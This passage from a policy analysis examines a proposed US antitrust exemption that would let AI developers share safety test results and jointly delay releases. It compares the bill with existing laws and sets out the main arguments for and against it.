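It also makes the exemption less useful to a cautious lawyer. A judge may be unable to decide what a company's purpose was until both sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses, so a company could spend millions of dollars before it won. Schnabel and Crane want engineers to be able to call their counterparts quickly, but under this bill a cautious lawyer would still want to know what they planned to discuss, who would receive the information and how the company would control it.

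### Agreements to delay or limit AI

The second exemption would allow much more than safety testing requires. Companies could agree to delay or limit the release, use, development or training of AI if their only purpose was to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not have to wait for an answer, set an end date for the restriction or tell the FTC.

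The Justice Department could use the notice only to decide whether to seek an injunction, and would have to keep it secret even if someone filed a freedom-of-information request. Some secrecy is justified because a notice might describe a flaw that nobody has fixed. But customers and smaller developers might never learn that an agreement existed.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the companies if they failed to prove good faith and exclusive purpose. If they proved both, the Attorney General would have to show that the agreement was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall, not just that it harmed customers. A pause might increase those risks by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

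Suppose Firm A and Firm B find that their next models both give useful help with pathogens, and they agree to delay both for three months. At the earlier example's $5 a month for each of 10 million subscribers, the delay costs customers $150 million. Customers could recover triple that amount, $450 million, from the firms without an exemption, but nothing with one. The loss may be justified if the delay prevents an epidemic, but under the bill, people outside the two firms and the Justice Department might not know enough to judge.

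The bill's safeguards are also weaker for agreements to delay or limit AI. Its list of forbidden conduct covers price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolising, boycotts, and exchanges of price or cost information. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), a press release from Senator Jim Banks' office, presents these as limits on the whole bill. In the U.S. Senate text, however, the list applies only to the first exemption, for sharing information and assistance, and not to agreements to delay or limit AI.

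This makes little difference to price-fixing, because setting a price is not a way of delaying or limiting AI. It matters more for boycotts, because the second exemption covers limits on "artificial intelligence", not just on the companies' own models. Several leading developers and cloud providers could agree not to host a small company's model and claim that they were limiting the deployment of something dangerous. This would resemble the gas utilities' alleged refusal to supply unapproved burners. The small company could sue if it discovered the agreement and doubted the claim, and the companies would have to prove that security was their exclusive purpose.

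The sponsors may have left the list out for a practical reason. An agreement to keep a new model away from suspected distillers is a kind of boycott, so a complete ban on boycotts could defeat the exemption. A narrower solution would be to let companies agree only on limits to their own models.

### Firm A's test under the bill

Firm A's 10,000 prompts show how hard "exclusive purpose" would be to apply. Suppose Firm A and Firm B arrange the test together, the 9,000 dangerous prompts all concern biological weapons, and a customer later claims that the exchange of results harmed competition. The biological prompts clearly address a covered risk, but the 1,000 coding tasks may not, even if Firm A is honest about them.

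Firm A says it wants to know whether Firm B's model writes login pages and payment forms with security holes. Those holes could hurt many people, but an insecure login page is not an offensive cyber weapon, and most websites are not critical infrastructure, so the test may fall outside the exemption even if Firm A's safety purpose is sincere. Firm A would have a stronger case if it asked the model to write software for attacking a network.

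If the coding tasks fall outside the bill, the court must decide whether they are an insubstantial part of the test. The bill sets no percentage. American tax law uses similar language for charities, which must not devote a substantial part of their activities to lobbying. In Seasongood v. Commissioner (1955), an appeals court held that less than 5% of a group's time and effort was not substantial. In Haswell v. United States (1974), another court held that a group's lobbying was substantial when it took up between about 16% and 20% of the budget. Judges in tax cases also consider the circumstances, and an antitrust court would not have to follow their decisions.

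Firm A's result depends on what the court counts. The last column uses 5% as an illustrative limit and keeps the 9,000 biological prompts unchanged.

| Measure | Coding share of the test | Most coding tasks within a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 10% | 473 |
| Tokens in the answers | About 36% | 94 |

The coding tasks fall between the two tax cases in number of prompts but are well above both in volume of answers. Volume of answers seems the better measure for a test between rivals, because the answers are what Firm A could use in its own product. But a court might also consider staff time or the commercial value of the results, and 94 well-chosen tasks could be worth more to a product team than 1,000 carelessly chosen ones.

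The court would also have to decide whether all 10,000 prompts are a single action. If they are, Firm A could lose the exemption for the whole test because of the coding tasks. The biological tests keep their protection if the court treats the coding tasks separately. Even without the exemption, the test could be legal under ordinary antitrust rules.

The exemption would also depend on how Firm A used the results. Firm A could study which biological prompts Firm B's model refused and strengthen its own model's refusals, because that reduces a covered risk. It could not rely on the exemption if it tried to attract Firm B's customers using the finding that Firm B's model wrongly refuses harmless chemistry questions. Firm B's June launch date would also be a problem unless the firms could show that they needed it to deal with the danger.

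Firm A could avoid most of this uncertainty by separating the tests. It could run the biological prompts under a joint agreement and the coding tasks from an ordinary customer account, within Firm B's terms.

### The laws that already exist

The closest model for the bill is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not block companies from legitimately sharing information about cyberattacks. Some companies remained nervous, and Congress passed the Act 20 months later. It lets competitors share signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, and give each other related help. An AI developer could use the Act to warn a rival that hackers were trying to steal model weights, but it would not cover a warning that a model had explained how to grow a pathogen.

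The 2015 Act has stricter limits than the Schiff–Banks bill in two respects. Its ban on anticompetitive conduct applies to everything the Act permits. It also names customer lists and "information regarding future competitive planning", which the new bill does not mention. For AI developers, future competitive planning would include launch dates and unreleased abilities, which a test is most likely to expose. Adding those words to the new bill would not stop companies from reporting a danger.

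Congress also gave the 2015 Act an expiry date, let it lapse for several weeks in 2025, and then revived it. The Schiff–Banks bill has no expiry date. Adding one would create some uncertainty for companies, but it would also make Congress review how they had used the exemption, which is useful when their notices are secret.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, can also protect companies from triple damages. To qualify, they must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The agencies then publish the participants' names and the project's purpose. If a court later finds that the project broke antitrust law, the companies owe customers only their actual losses, provided the conduct was within the scope of the notice.

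Schnabel and Crane argue that this Act rarely helps because urgent AI research moves too fast for formal contracts. Their objection is fair when an engineer discovers a dangerous flaw and urgently needs to share it, but it is much weaker for planned tests between rivals, who need a written contract anyway.

Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe what they intend to do, and the department states whether it currently plans to sue. The letter doesn't bind customers or state governments, and the department can change its position later. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Either can take months, which is too slow for an urgent warning but might suit companies that want to test each other's models every year.

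The agencies have moved faster in an emergency. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, they promised to answer requests about public health projects within seven days of receiving all the necessary information. That July, the Justice Department told six drug companies, which had agreed not to exchange prices, that it would not challenge their plan to share information about manufacturing antibody treatments. The agencies could adopt a similar procedure for AI safety without a new law.

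For larger projects, the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants an antitrust defence. The Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose, and antitrust officials monitor the companies' conduct. The process is slow and would give the government considerable influence over a test, but it provides the independent approval that the Schiff–Banks bill lacks for joint delays.

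| Route | What companies must do | What the public learns | Protection from customers' lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff–Banks bill, sharing information | Control how they use it | Nothing | Full, if they prove their purpose |
| Schiff–Banks bill, joint delay | Notify the Justice Department first | Nothing | Full, if they prove their purpose |
| 2015 cybersecurity law | Share only for cybersecurity | Nothing | Full, for covered exchanges |
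| Joint research law | Notify both agencies within 90 days of signing | Who is taking part and why | Rule of reason; no triple damages |
| Business review letter | Describe the plan and wait | The plan and the department's answer | None |

Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

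### The case for an exemption

The best evidence that antitrust fears have prevented useful cooperation concerns distillation. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. He said that, because of antitrust concerns, they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Each developer sees only the accounts on its own service, so several may need to compare records to recognise a single campaign. If one developer blocks a distiller, the distiller can move to another developer's service.

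Schnabel and Crane use the same reasoning to defend joint limits on releases. A developer could protect a powerful new model from distillation by offering it only to trusted partners at first, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But a distiller needs access to only one comparable model, so this restriction fails if another company releases such a model to everyone. If the companies agreed to restrict their models together, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal limit on output.

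They also suggest that companies may want to give the government more time to test unreleased models. A recent executive order asks for a voluntary 30-day review. A company that allowed 90 days would give its rivals a two-month head start unless they agreed to do the same. Congress could solve this problem without an exemption by requiring the same review period of every company.

Felstead also favours clearer protection, but expects courts to uphold most joint safety work under existing law. These positions are consistent because a company may not want to pay for a lawsuit even if it would probably win.

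The bill has supporters across the political spectrum, including Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said that companies that can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks, Google's John Connell welcomed the chance to collaborate on standards and benchmarks as well as threats. Shared benchmarks would make tests easier to compare, but they could also help established companies exclude a newcomer, as private standards did in the boiler and electrical conduit industries.

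The evidence that companies need an exemption for testing is weaker than the evidence about distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 without one, and the Frontier Model Forum's members had already agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities. Much of the other evidence consists of statements by companies that would benefit from an exemption and private remarks by their employees. Schnabel and Crane acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries also discourage cooperation. An exemption would not remove those obstacles.

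### The case against an exemption

Opposition grew sharply in September, after Amodei proposed an industry-wide slowdown and asked for antitrust permission to coordinate it. Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The regulations could keep new competitors out, and the exemption would let established companies cooperate. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

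Two Republican senators rejected the idea at a Senate hearing the same day, according to a Politico report reproduced in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that AI executives were using warnings of disaster to protect a monopoly, and that they should stop if they were about to destroy the world. Josh Hawley asked whether three or four of history's most powerful companies wanted exemptions "so that they can, what, collude together?"

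The Trump administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", a business term for building an advantage that keeps competitors away, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the request as a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), critics of corporate power, make a similar argument in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, a Washington Monthly article that calls the request "a ruse" and proposes a different structure for safety talks.

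These objections are strongest against joint slowdowns. If the leading companies all release new models later, they save money and face less pressure from one another, whether or not anyone becomes safer. Cruz also identifies a weakness in the companies' position, since any of them can delay its own dangerous model without an exemption. The companies answer that a less careful rival would then take the lead, but that is a better argument for a law that binds every developer than for a private agreement among a few.

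The objections apply less to the first half of the Schiff–Banks bill. A firm does not become a monopolist by telling a rival that the rival's model gives dangerous advice. The bill is also open to small developers and creates no new regulations for them to obey, so it lacks the combination that alarmed Ferguson. The senators introduced it seven weeks before Amodei's essay, mainly to counter Chinese distillation. But they put information sharing and joint delays in the same bill, which made it easy to oppose both. A bill limited to tests and warnings would give critics less to object to and still cover nearly everything a cross-developer evaluation needs.

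### The attempt to use the defence bill

Schiff and Banks first tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. Their amendment, dated 13 July 2026, appears in the Congressional Record on the same pages as the unrelated *Senate Resolution 801* (2026). It was narrower than the bill they introduced ten days later. It did not name distillation among the risks from hostile countries, and it protected exchanges of information for "coordinating strategies" to delay AI, while the later bill also protects the agreements themselves.

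The amendment also measured exclusive purpose differently. Its test was whether more than an insubstantial part of the information or assistance served other purposes, while the later bill applies that test to the "relevant action". The amendment's wording would have been worse for Firm A, because about 36% of the output it received was code. Under the bill's wording, Firm A can argue that the right measure is the 10% of prompts that concerned coding.

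The exemption seems to have dropped out of the defence bill during negotiations. Gold (2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow version earlier in the year, but the article's mid-September headline, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, refers only to an attempt. The separate Schiff–Banks bill remained a proposal.

### Guidance without an exemption

Most of the antitrust experts who answered the Chamber opposed a special exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, or prompt answers to requests for business review letters. The Chamber represents businesses and doesn't name the experts it quotes, so readers can't check their clients or interests. Still, a business group might have been expected to find more enthusiasm for an exemption.

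One expert argued that the agencies can change or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law that technology has made outdated. The expert also objected to any rule that would let safety benefits outweigh harm to competition, because such a rule may conflict with the Supreme Court's ruling against the professional engineers. Another preferred direct regulation of AI developers, and a third thought a standards organisation could handle safety within existing law. The expert who recommended business review letters had little confidence in the current agencies. At least one respondent wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination.

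Guidance would not stop consumer lawsuits like Buist v. Anthropic. Judges may find official guidance persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. Another weakness is that the agencies can easily change their guidance, as they did when they withdrew the 2000 guidelines.

Guidance alone might be enough for tests of a rival's released model. The agencies could confirm that they will not normally challenge two developers that test public models, keep the models' answers from their product teams and remain free to decide what to release. They could list the facts that testers should never exchange, starting with launch dates, prices and customers. They could also explain how to report an urgent danger in an unreleased model without revealing its launch date, and promise to answer difficult requests within seven days, as they did in 2020.
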